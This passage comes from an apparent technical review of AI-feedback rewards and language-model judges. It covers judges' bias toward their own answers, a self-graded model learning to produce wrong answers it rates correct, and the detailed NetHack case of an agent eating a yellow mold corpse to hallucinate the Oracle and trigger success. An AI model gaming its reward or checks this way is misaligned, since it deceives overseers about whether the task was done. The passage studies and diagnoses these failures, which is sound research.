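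Sharma and colleagues use a toy problem with 100 actions to illustrate one possible reason for the main result. The teacher's actions rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. If the student imitates the teacher, it moves straight to the better actions. Learning from preferences between its own actions leads it to the best of those, but almost none of them are near the 80th percentile. In the chatbot experiments, however, each pair included one answer from the teacher, so this explanation fits them only loosely.

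The control shows that when a stronger model labels the preferences, the gain can come from access to that model, but it doesn't show that preferences are useless. Sharma and colleagues limit their claim to AI feedback, because people often find it much easier to choose a good answer than to write one. They also expect preferences to help when the pairs include very good answers and the labels are reliable. Their explanation can't account for the direct-scoring result in helpful dialogue, where the starting model was the only teacher and people judged the outcome.

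Later work gives a clearer case of improvement without a stronger model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics problems. The model solved each problem and then answered "Is the answer correct?" about its own solution. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly matching a run that used the true answers as its reward.

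Some of that rise may reflect learning to put the final answer in the required format, which a model without instruction training often fails to do. A model can still learn a good deal from its own judgements. With much longer training, however, accuracy collapsed while the reward the model gave its own answers kept rising, as it learned to produce wrong answers that it judged to be correct. Showing it the true answer in as few as 1% of its evaluations largely prevented this.

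### What a reward model inherits before it sees a label

Background knowledge can come from the reward model as well as the labeller. Unlike Motif's small network, a reward model for chatbots usually starts as a complete language model, which developers then retrain on preferences, so it already has biases before the retraining begins.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured these inclinations in ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This ranks the whole vocabulary instead of only the answers a chatbot happens to produce. They then looked up the ranks of 263 words that psychologists had classified as relating to agency, such as "success" and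 "skills", or to communion, such as "love" and "friends".

Across 27 positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed in another 27 prompts that asked about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, and the Llama-based models still had more communion words than agency words among their top ten answers, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based models had 5 communion words and no agency words.

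Developers might have used different preferences for the two families, so the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two narrowed early, settled about a third of the way through training and never closed. They also varied the number of preferences, using a second dataset:

| Starting models | Preferences | Gap at the end of training |
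|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 53,000 | remained |
| Llama and Gemma | about 106,000 | largely gone |
| Qwen and either of the others | about 100,000 | remained |
| Llama and Gemma, with a different training method | over 630,000 | remained large |

The last row comes from reward models that other researchers trained with a method designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text. The method may also preserve the original model's inclinations, so the row doesn't show that 630,000 ordinary preferences would fail.

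Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assign to these words before any reward training. The most likely explanation is that ordinary preference data rarely indicate whether freedom is greater than love, and where the labels give no guidance, the trained reward keeps the leanings of the model it started from. Replacing the labeller would not change this unless the new labels covered those comparisons. However, the main evidence concerns one-word answers, and the effect could be weaker or stronger in the whole paragraphs written by a chatbot trained on such a reward.

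### Grading a question without knowing the answer

On factual questions, the labeller may prefer a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. In research on this problem, the labeller is usually called a judge and often marks single answers as correct or incorrect.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, collected 1,200 answers to questions in business, finance, mathematics and reasoning, and had people mark them as correct or incorrect. They gave language models pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, and asked which was more correct. Each model had also answered the questions itself, so they could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table gives agreement with the human labels as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement.

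| Reference answer shown to the judge | GPT-4o, questions it got right | GPT-4o, questions it got wrong | Llama 3.3 70B, questions it got right | Llama 3.3 70B, questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| The judge's own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| A correct answer written by a person | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

Showing the judge its own answer helps when that answer is right and appears to hurt when it is wrong. GPT-4o looks better with its own answers when results are averaged over all questions, because it got most of them right. A correct reference almost removes the difference between the columns. With correct references, Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, graded single answers more reliably than GPT-4o did with its own references (0.63 against 0.52).

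Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, dispute that answering and judging are so closely linked. Their eleven judges also judged more accurately on questions they could answer. But the judges tended to mark answers as correct whether or not they were, and their approval rates were 11 to 22 percentage points too high. Most answers to easy questions are correct, so a judge that approves nearly everything scores well on them without using its ability to answer them. After controlling for whether the graded answer was right, the correlation between answering and judging was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never above 0.5.

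This objection applies to marking single answers, but it can't explain the results in the table above. Each pair there contains exactly one correct answer, so a judge gains nothing by approving everything. The judges failed on some pairs because they didn't know the answer, not simply because the pairs were hard to compare, since they handled the same pairs well once they had a correct reference. Those judges date from 2024. Newer models can answer many more questions, so this limit affects them on fewer pairs, but it still exists.

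Judges can also be more likely to accept errors they made themselves. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models graded wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Judges accepted their own mistakes more often than other models' mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. This matters for training a model on its own judgements, as Rentschler and Roberts did. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that using several judges helps only if their mistakes differ.

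### When the reference contradicts the judge

A correct reference helps only if the judge uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) tested this by replacing the reference with a different answer. One swap replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with someone who had never played football. The judge only had to say whether an answer agreed with the reference it was given, so it should have marked an answer naming the substitute as correct.

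This is close to a direct test for substitution, because it changes the facts supplied to the judge and checks whether the judge's verdict changes with them. The table shows how often judges were right on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacement was a random answer of the same general type.

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
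| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The older judges often rejected an answer that plainly matched the new reference. This problem almost disappeared when the new reference agreed with the judge's background knowledge, which shows that the judges could follow the instructions. It was worst for well-known people and long-established facts and mildest for facts that change quickly, so background knowledge overrode the reference most where that knowledge was strongest.

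Instructing GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced its loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2, because the extra reasoning gave the model more opportunity to rely on its prior knowledge.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of model judges, but in their own tests GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, which suggests otherwise. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that stronger models may be worse, based on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information in another task. Its check of actual grading covered only 50 examples with GPT-4o. The GPT-5 results are better evidence because they measure grading directly, although they come from a simple test in which the new fact is a single name shown to the judge.

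A judge is sometimes right to overrule a reference answer. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of 40 GPT-4-written reference answers in a widely used benchmark were wrong or inconsistent. When they deliberately gave judges wrong references, the judges usually followed them and rejected correct answers, although they occasionally spotted the mistake. The questions were mostly difficult finance calculations, where a judge has little confidence in an answer of its own. A judge that questions the reference is useful when the reference is somebody's opinion of the right answer, but it should accept a reference that records what happened in an environment, even a surprising one.

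### Where programs grade and where models do

Current practice avoids many of these problems by using a model's judgement only where a program can't check the result. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. For mathematics, a program compares the answer with the correct one, and GPT-5.6 Luna grades only answers the program can't match, such as descriptions in words. For search questions, the program first looks for an exact match, and the model rechecks answers that fail. The model is the main grader only in a benchmark with long written answers, where it receives a reference for every question.

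Preferences are still used for conduct and quality, which have no answer key. Claude, for example, ranks responses using Anthropic's constitution. Strong models can now agree with experts on such matters about as well as experts agree with each other. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models rated 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's ratings correlated at 0.59 with the experts', compared with 0.57 between experts and 0.43 for the much weaker Qwen3.8-27B. The exception was soundness, the criterion that probably depends most on whether an idea would work in practice.

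A few true labels can help correct a judge's errors, but *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. Laboratories are usually in this situation when they test their newest model.

### Judging what an agent did on a website

A judge deciding whether an agent has booked a flight typically has to rely on screenshots or page text and on the agent's own account of what it did. The error rates above come from experiments on written answers, so they don't transfer directly to agents. Judges' tendency to approve too much is still a particular concern, because agents often fail on hard tasks and every failure the judge approves is rewarded.

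Suppose a judge approves 90% of successful attempts and 20% of failed ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it would be right 85% of the time. Its usefulness for training depends heavily on how good the agent already is:

| Agent's success rate | Successes rewarded, per 100 attempts | Failures rewarded, per 100 attempts | Share of rewards that go to failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 18 | 67% |
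| 50% | 45 | 10 | 18% |
| 90% | 81 | 2 | 2% |

The same judge is therefore least reliable when training begins, which is when the agent most needs guidance. Asking the judge for a preference between two attempts doesn't avoid the problem, because if both failed, it can only choose the one that looks more like a success.

The agent's explanations can make this worse. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that showing a judge the reasoning behind an answer can by itself mislead the judge, whether the judge or another model wrote the answer. An agent's log is full of such reasoning, and a judge can't tell from a line like "I selected the morning flight and confirmed the booking" whether the payment went through.

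A program with access to the airline's records could check for the booking directly, much as a written answer can be checked against a correct reference. Without that access, the judge has to rely on how websites usually work. Suppose most airlines show "Reservation received" only after payment, but one shows it for an unpaid booking that it cancels after an hour. A judge that sees only the final page will approve paid and unpaid bookings alike, and the agent will learn to stop before paying.

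## What goes wrong when an agent optimises the learned reward

An agent is reward hacking when it raises its reward without doing what the designers intended. For example, it might stop before paying for a flight because its judge approves unpaid bookings. Reading the labels seldom reveals this problem, but a trained agent's behaviour does if someone measures more than the reward.

### The hallucinated Oracle

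The most detailed case comes from the Motif experiments on NetHack. In the oracle task, the environment gives a reward of 50 when the agent gets near the Oracle, a character who lives on the fifth level of the dungeon or below. Agents trained only on that reward, or only on the reward learned from the labels, never found the Oracle. An agent trained on the sum of the two rewards succeeded in about 30% of episodes. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

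When Klissarov and colleagues looked at how the agent played, they found that it almost never went past the first level. Pierluca D'Oro, one of Motif's two lead researchers, describes its routine in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*:

1. The agent survives on the first level for thousands of steps, until a monster called a yellow mold appears.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse, which makes the hero hallucinate. Monsters now look like randomly chosen creatures from elsewhere in the game.
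3. It lets a monster come close and doesn't attack it.
4. Eventually the monster looks like the Oracle, and the environment declares the task complete.

The environment's success check only tests whether the Oracle's symbol is in a square near the agent's symbol. D'Oro calls the agent's behaviour wireheading, because the agent interferes with the sensor its reward depends on.

A success rate of 30% seems too high for this trick if the monster's hallucinated appearance changes only once per turn. NetHack has about 385 kinds of monster, so the hero would need about 137 turns beside a monster for a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle, and a beginner's hero would rarely survive that long. The researchers later clarified that the agent had found a way to avoid the danger by pressing Enter, which changes the appearance without advancing the game's clock, so the monster can't attack. With one chance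 in 385 per press, a thousand presses would succeed about 93% of the time.

The success rate alone did not reveal this, but the dungeon level did, because the real Oracle never appears on the first level. A practitioner can catch this kind of failure by logging a quantity that real success would have to change. Zheng and colleagues later used the same task to evaluate ONI. They mention that agents can hack the task but keep it as a hard test of exploration, so their success rates don't show how many agents reached the real Oracle.

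### Changing the check and changing the prompt

Klissarov and colleagues also trained agents on a stricter version of the task, which counts a success only if the hero isn't hallucinating. With both rewards, the agent still succeeded in some episodes, though less often than before. So the agent could find the real Oracle, but the loophole had been easier. The researchers expect naming the task in the prompt to help further, because the dungeon has two branches and the Oracle is in only one.

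Another experiment kept the original check but reworded the labeller's prompt. The new prompt uses "messages" instead of "descriptions" for the captions, and includes instructions to comment on uncertainty and to pick the message that shows improvement with respect to the goal. Although a person would read the two prompts as the same request, the agent trained with the new one went down the dungeon to look for the Oracle and showed no sign of the hallucination trick.

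| Learned reward | Success check | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | Learned nothing useful |
| Original prompt | None (labels only) | Played cautiously and didn't find the Oracle |
| Original prompt | Original | Succeeded in about 30% of episodes, mostly by hallucinating |
| Original prompt | Hero must not be hallucinating | Found the real Oracle, but succeeded less often |
| Reworded prompt | Original | Went down to find the real Oracle |

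The two prompts led to no significant difference in performance on the ordinary score task, with or without the environment reward. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that rewording matters less when many kinds of play can succeed. A developer who compared the prompts only by score would have concluded that the wording didn't matter. To notice the problem, they would need to train agents with several wordings and compare the agents' behaviour as well as their scores.

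D'Oro concludes that engineers may find it hard to predict whether such a system will behave as intended. The evidence is thin because it comes from two wordings and one labeller from 2023. It also doesn't show which of the changes made the difference.

### Was the fault in the labels, the check or their sum?

The researchers call the oracle case "misalignment by composition", which they define as misaligned behaviour that emerges when an agent optimises a combination of rewards, each of which leads to aligned behaviour if optimised alone.

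The check was clearly wrong because it counted a picture of the Oracle as the Oracle, and it would have done so for any agent that got that far. Making the check stricter removed the benefit of hallucinating, although the labels stayed the same.

The labels contributed too, though it is hard to identify a wrong one. Llama 2 only compared messages and never suggested the trick, which the agent found by trial and error during reinforcement learning. The learned reward probably taught the agent some of the necessary skills. Its highest-scoring messages include several about killing monsters and two that offer the hero a corpse to eat. Favouring these messages is sensible for ordinary play, since a player has to fight and avoid starving, but killing monsters and eating corpses are also the steps that lead to the hallucination.

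Rewording the prompt made the trick disappear, so it depended on particular labels as well as a bad check. The stricter check was the better remedy because it made the trick worthless. With only the reworded prompt, hallucinating would still have earned 50, and an agent that trained for longer might have discovered it.

Combining the two rewards explains less than the name suggests. The agent trained on the task reward alone was "aligned" only in the sense that it learned nothing, as D'Oro acknowledges by calling it incompetent. Because it never earned the reward, it couldn't reveal a loophole in it. The two rewards were also weighted very unequally for this task, at 10 for the environment reward and 0.1 for the learned reward, so one success added 500 while a single message added a fraction of a point. The learned reward helped the agent survive until it could earn the 500, but had little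 influence on how it did so.

Adding rewards together can cause a failure even when each reward works alone. Suppose one reward gives 10 to exploring and 0 to playing safe, and another gives 0 to exploring and 10 to playing safe. A reckless mixture of the two behaviours gets 6 from each. An agent that maximises either reward alone chooses the intended behaviour, but an agent that maximises the sum chooses the mixture, which gets 12 instead of 10. The oracle case is different because the check alone already gave hallucinating the maximum score.

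The problem is therefore best described as a flaw in the environment reward that became dangerous once the labels had made the agent competent. Potential-based shaping would not have helped, because it preserves the optimal policies of the environment reward, and under this check those include any policy that reliably makes the agent hallucinate the Oracle.

Improving the labeller wouldn't necessarily have helped either. Agents trained on labels from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 found the Oracle much more consistently than agents trained on labels from the two smaller versions. But if those agents mostly used the trick, as the main agent did, their higher success rate shows that the better-informed labeller produced a more reliable exploit rather than a better agent.

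### Rewards that go out of date or can't remember

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues replaced Motif's message count with an instruction to avoid repetition. This worked only when they collected the labels during training and also gave the learned reward past observations as input. They tried all four combinations, and if either condition was missing, performance collapsed, as measured by the score, the number of locations explored and the dungeon level.

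Labels collected in advance go out of date because training changes what the agent does. Suppose a learned reward is 5 too high for 1% of the recorded observations and correct for the rest. Its average error on the recordings is only 0.05. But the agent is trained to find high reward, so it moves towards the overrated observations. If it spends 60% of its time there, the reward's average error on what the agent sees is 3.

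The study's appendix makes the same point mathematically. It treats the learned score as a forecast $h$ of future reward and splits the trained policy's loss of value into three terms, one of which is

$$c_3\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \pi}\left[h(s') - \tilde V^*(s')\right]$$

Here $c_3$ is a non-negative constant and $\tilde V^*$ is the best achievable value in a version of the task that includes the forecast. The average is over the states that the current policy $\pi$ visits. A forecast that was accurate on old recordings can therefore become harmful as $\pi$ changes, unless new labels correct it in the states the agent now visits.

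If a reward depends only on the current observation, an agent can also keep collecting it by repeating the same event. "The door opens." is among the messages that Motif's reward scores highest. Suppose it scores 1.5, the message for closing a door scores 0, and an agent spends 1,000 steps opening and closing the same door. Without a count that lowers the reward for repeated messages, the agent receives 750, while an agent that opens 20 different doors on its way through the dungeon receives 30.

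New labels can't fix this, because the reward function scores one message at a time. A labeller that compares the two sequences will prefer the second, but the function can only lower the score of "The door opens." everywhere, which also removes the reward for opening a door that leads somewhere new. As with the conflation of reward and value that Marklund and colleagues describe, the agent can get stuck even when the labels are sensible.

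Giving the function a memory is not enough if the labels are old. A memory lets the function recognise repetition, but it has to learn from examples that repetition is bad. If the recorded agents never opened and closed a door 500 times, no label covers that behaviour. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues likewise attribute the collapse with old labels to the agent's policy changing often during training.

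This also suggests why Motif did well with labels collected in advance and a reward based on one message at a time. The count covers the episode so far and is always up to date, so it makes up for both weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues found that a reward based on word similarity performed well with such a count but failed completely without it.

When this happens, training logs show the learned reward per episode still rising while the number of different places or messages the agent encounters levels off or falls. A high share of repeated observations within single episodes is another sign of the same fault.

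### Long messages and other surface features

A labeller can respond to how a message looks as well as to what it means. Klissarov and colleagues thought that Llama 2's bias towards longer messages might make the reward worse, but they didn't measure the size of the effect. Their published examples show that length alone doesn't determine the score. One of the longest messages, in which a character lets the hero off "with a spanking", has one of the lowest scores.

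If the learned reward is even slightly higher for longer messages, an agent could exploit this. NetHack combines descriptions of everything on a square into one message, so a square with a staircase and a helmet gives a longer message than a bare staircase. The agent could get more reward by visiting cluttered squares, whether or not it can use anything there. If the messages it triggers get longer on average during training but it doesn't get further in the game, it is probably exploiting message length.

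Some of the other highest-scoring messages are also hard to justify. "It's a wall" gives the hero almost no information, and "The black naga hatchling bites!" means that the hero is being hurt. The labeller may associate bites with combat, and combat with progress. Motif's threshold doesn't remove such errors, because it affects only low-scoring messages. Reading the top of the list takes a few minutes and can reveal them before any agent has trained on them.

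### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a reward for a failed attempt, and a false negative is a missing reward for a successful one. Vision-language models make both errors. In examples from *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, rated videos of robots from 1 to 5. It gave only a 2 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open, and a 5 to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel.

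A false negative deprives the agent of some guidance, but a false positive rewards a failure, so the agent has a reason to repeat it and can earn the reward again each time. This matters most when the error is systematic, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes systematic error as a particular risk of labels from language models.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested an added reward that measured the similarity between an agent's behaviour and a written instruction, so its results apply only indirectly to rewards fitted to preferences. The tests used three environments where the environment reward is rare: Montezuma's Revenge, a hard Minigrid navigation task and Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The similarity models gave high scores even when the researchers reversed the behaviour, added "do not" to the instruction or put two steps in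 the wrong order. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received reward for falling off cliffs.

The table gives the scores for one of the two similarity models tested. The exploration bonus rewards new observations and uses no language model. The agent receives the corrected reward only once per instruction, and only when similarity exceeds a high threshold. The reward is smaller for instructions that the model classifies as completed too often.

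| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity and exploration bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Corrected similarity | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Corrected similarity and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The uncorrected reward was worse than no added reward in all three environments. The correction helped a lot in Minigrid, but combining the corrected reward with the exploration bonus was barely better there than using the bonus alone. In Crafter, every version with the similarity reward did worse than no added reward. Adding the corrected reward to the bonus clearly improved results only in Montezuma's Revenge.

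Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of error directly by building an artificial reward that was correct at every subgoal and then damaging it. One version lost some of the subgoal rewards (false negatives), and the other gained one-off rewards of 0.1 at random places on the map (false positives). The false positives did more harm, but the comparison may have been unequal. On a map with 1,000 places and 10 subgoals, an error rate of 20% would remove about 2 correct rewards or add 200 false ones. If each subgoal is worth 1, the false rewards total 20, twice as much as all the subgoals together.

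Huang and colleagues also argue theoretically that the resulting loss has an upper limit if the reward expresses a forecast of value that is never too high. A single overestimate can break this condition, and the limit is then no longer guaranteed. The argument shows that false positives can be worse, but not that they always are. They add that their very sparse tasks may exaggerate the effect, and that rewarding a partly correct attempt sometimes helps an agent explore.

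More recent work on robots finds the same problem with stronger models. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent learned to assemble a nut using only a vision-language model's reward. The reward rose throughout training, but the agent never completed the task, because the model often announced success too early. *SOLE-R1* (2026) separates two kinds of failure by comparing the success that the rewarding model perceives with true success:

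| Perceived success | True success | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Reward hacking: the agent has found false positives |
| Low | Low | Weak signal: the reward is too flat or noisy to learn from |

General-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly in the first way, while the specialised SOLE-R1 model more often failed in the second. All the models missed brief events, misjudged objects that were partly out of view, and gave moderate scores when an object was only close to its target or lined up with it. An agent can easily learn to get these moderate scores by moving the object next to the target and leaving it there.

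*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quantifies the same comparison with several measures, including the gap between the reward and a trusted verdict, and how often failures newly earn reward. In one example, a model answers a question about a chart correctly but invents the visual evidence. The reward is high because the answer is right, so the verdict has to cover the evidence as well.

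A stricter threshold can reduce false positives. *VLAW* (2026) found that a small vision-language model too often answered "yes" when asked whether a robot had succeeded. Counting an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the false positives in a hand-checked sample of 40 attempts. A stricter threshold usually also produces more false negatives. If these become too common, the agent hardly ever gets a reward, which is the failure in the second row of the table above.

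A high reward can be a sign that training is going wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a language model on questions whose answer keys were all wrong, using wrong answers the model had given earlier. Because the model already tended to give these answers, its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct answer keys, but its accuracy on real tests fell. When the labeller and the agent share background knowledge, a reward that is easy to earn may show only that they agree.

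## Testing the labeller by renaming and rewriting the environment

An experimenter can test whether the labeller used anything from the environment, or only what it already knew, by changing one thing and checking whether the labels change. One option is to hide what the labeller would recognise, such as the name of the game, and leave the rules alone. Labels that depend on recognition should then get worse. The other option is to keep the names but change the rules so that a different outcome is better. If the labels stay the same, the labeller is substituting what it already knew for information from the environment.

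Checking the trained agent as well as the labels is useful because the same change can affect them differently. The tests range from writing a new prompt, which takes the least effort, to building a new version of the environment, which takes the most.

### Taking hints out of the prompt

Before collecting any labels, a researcher can test the labeller's knowledge of the environment by asking it questions. When Klissarov and colleagues questioned FLAN-T5 XXL, it misidentified NetHack as a first-person shooter.

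A model that doesn't know the game, such as FLAN-T5, could also serve as a control. Some messages, such as "You feel healthy!", sound good to any reader. If FLAN-T5's labels trained an agent nearly as well as Llama 2's, the useful information would have to come mostly from the wording of the messages. A worse result would be harder to interpret, because FLAN-T5 is also generally a weaker model.

The researchers call the Motif prompt without hints about good play a zero-knowledge prompt, but it removes much less knowledge than the name suggests. The labeller still reads that it is judging progress in NetHack and still has to recall the game's goal before it answers.

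That agents trained on the resulting labels play well is therefore evidence that the reward contains a lot of background knowledge, although someone who took the prompt's name literally might conclude the opposite.

A stricter version would delete the game's name too. That might not hide the game, because any model trained on text about NetHack would probably recognise messages such as "You kill the grid bug!" and "The black naga hatchling bites!" A simple check is to show the labeller the edited prompt and ask which game the messages come from.

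*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* measures the effect of removing a task description. In its system, Pinductor, a language model writes the rules of a small environment as a program, and a planner uses the program to choose actions. The language model doesn't label preferences, so the results show how well it guesses rules, not how it would judge outcomes. The table gives the average reward per episode on four grid tasks, where a random agent gets less than 0.03.

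| Task | Full description | No description |
|---|---|---|
| Find the goal in a corner | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Cross four rooms | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Get past a wall of lava | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Unlock a door with a key | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The figures without a description come from only nine episodes per task, so the small difference on the last task means little. On the lava task, however, the loss is total. That task's full description mentions that the lava has exactly one gap, which both tells the language model about the environment and gives it a cue for recall. Removing a description therefore takes away facts the model could not easily learn otherwise. It also leaves many cues in place, since the standard code template lists object types such as lava, keys and locked doors.

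### Withholding the objective

A label can reflect both a goal and beliefs about the rules. If the prompt omits the goal, the labels show how much of it the labeller supplies by itself.

In *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), Kwon, Xie and colleagues ran this test with GPT-3 on four classic two-player games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. In each game, both players choose between two actions, so there are four possible outcomes. GPT-3 read the payoffs for each outcome and picked the outcomes that met an objective, such as the highest total payoff or equal payoffs. An agent then learned to play with GPT-3's judgements as its reward. GPT-3 judged the outcomes directly instead of giving preferences between pairs. In the control condition, the prompt didn't mention an objective.

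| | Objective withheld | Objective stated |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GPT-3's labels | 19% | 61% |
| Accuracy of the trained agents | 54% | 88% |

GPT-3 had to be told the objective because nothing in these games indicates whether the user cares about fairness or the total payoff. In NetHack, though, the game's name alone implies a goal. A labeller that does well without a stated objective may therefore do so only because the environment has a conventional one.

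The agents were more accurate than the labels in both conditions. Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-3 no credit for an answer that included any wrong outcome, whereas an agent only had to reach one right outcome. An agent could also be right by chance. With the usual payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, three of the four outcomes are Pareto-optimal, meaning no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. An agent that picked an outcome at random would be right 75% of the time on that objective. The 54% is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3 inferred what the user wanted.

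Another experiment in the same study shows how to test for this more directly by reversing the objective. Ten people each chose a negotiating style, such as stubborn or polite, and answered "yes" or "no" to whether each of three sample negotiations showed it. The researchers trained one agent with these answers in GPT-3's prompt and another with every "yes" and "no" swapped. People rated how well each agent matched their style on a scale from 1 to 5, and the first averaged 3.7 and the second 1.6. If GPT-3's rewards had reflected a general notion of good negotiation instead of the examples, the two agents would have behaved alike.

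Explanations in the prompt also mattered. In the Ultimatum Game, a player accepts or rejects an offered share of some money. Users differ in the smallest share they will accept, so GPT-3 can't infer an individual user's limit from general knowledge. When it saw a single example of a user's choices, removing the example's short explanation lowered label accuracy by about 32% on average and agent accuracy by about 29%.

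These experiments concern the goal. They reveal little about beliefs, because the prompts described the outcomes that GPT-3 had to judge.

### Replacing the names

Renaming environments and objects is the obvious way to prevent recall, but it is hard to do thoroughly. Pinductor replaced their meaningful names with less informative labels. Performance dropped across the environments, but the language model's output still mentioned MiniGrid, the family of grids that includes Door Key, in 48 of the 50 runs. A mention doesn't prove that the model used prior knowledge of MiniGrid, and the paper treats the count only as a correlate.

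The effect also depends on which names change. In the Block task, a gripper has to stack six numbered blocks in order. The language model wrote its program in one attempt, and the researchers compared the program with the true environment in all 423,360 combinations of state and action.

| Change to the prompt | Programs tested | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 36% |
| Generic names for the code's classes | 20 | 55% |
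| Neutral sentence instead of the task description | 10 | 10% |

The difference between 36% and 55% could be due to chance, so renaming the classes had no detectable effect. The model could still have been using background knowledge, because the test shows only that these particular names carried little information. Replacing the description did far more damage, but it also removed facts about the task, and only 30% of the resulting programs ran.

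A model can sometimes work out what an object is without its name. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* gave a language model only sequences of actions and observations, with numbers in place of object names. On the task with the locked door, the model usually worked out which number was the key and which two were the closed and open door, because one action turned the closed door into the open one. It never recognised lava as dangerous, because the sequences didn't include rewards or show when an episode had ended. Some of this success may still be recall. The researchers base their claim that the model wasn't remembering the environment on Block, whose partially observable version they wrote themselves.

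A labeller that reads single captions, as in Motif, has no such sequences to learn from. If "you hold the key" becomes "you hold k", the labeller can't infer what k is for, so it has to guess between k and any other letter. This would happen whether the labeller had no fixed preference among objects or always preferred keys.

New names can also create problems. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) compared three kinds of name in a game designed so that knowledge of other games would not help. The player has to open every door in a vault with a limited number of actions. Searching the doors produces keys and several types of shard, and combining the right two shards makes a machine that supplies the missing keys. Claude Opus, acting as an agent rather than a labeller, played 40 episodes with each kind of name under the same rules.

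| Kind of name | Example | Episodes solved | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented words | mifkand | 24 of 40 | The agent imagined a fantasy game |
| Random strings | 5GOSZE6r | 0 of 40 | The agent lost track of its objects |
| Single letters | k | 26 of 40 | No invented rules or tracking errors |

With the invented words, the agent made up victory messages, a sphere that would reset the vault, and a hint about fusing three objects into a "masterglyph". The difference between 24 and 26 successes is negligible, so the only evidence favouring letters over invented words is what the agent wrote. With random strings, success fell from 65% to zero because the names were awkward to handle, since the rules were the same and the letters carried no useful knowledge either.

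A labeller doesn't have to track an inventory or type the names into commands, so random strings would probably harm it less. Invented words could still suggest a story to it. There are only 26 letters, while NetHack has hundreds of monsters, so a test that uses letters could rename only the objects that matter to the rule in question.

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues drew new letters at random for every episode, so that any accidental association with a letter would average out. This is harder with a learned reward. Motif's network processes messages character by character, and it couldn't learn what reward to give k if k meant something different in every pair. One solution is to rename objects only in the text given to the labeller, and to attach the resulting labels to the original observations. The reward network and the agent then receive the same input as before, so any systematic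 difference in the agent's behaviour must come from the labels.

The instructions need as much care as the names. In a second experiment, language models had to solve long divisions and could call tools with single-letter names, one of which returned the answer. Qwen3.5 27B found that tool in 2% of cases with the basic prompt and in 60% when the prompt added that exactly one tool could solve the problem. The names were equally uninformative both times, so the low score arose because the basic prompt gave the model no reason to search. A labeller that does badly on renamed captions may likewise need to be told that the letters stand for objects with different uses.

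### Changing the rules but keeping the names

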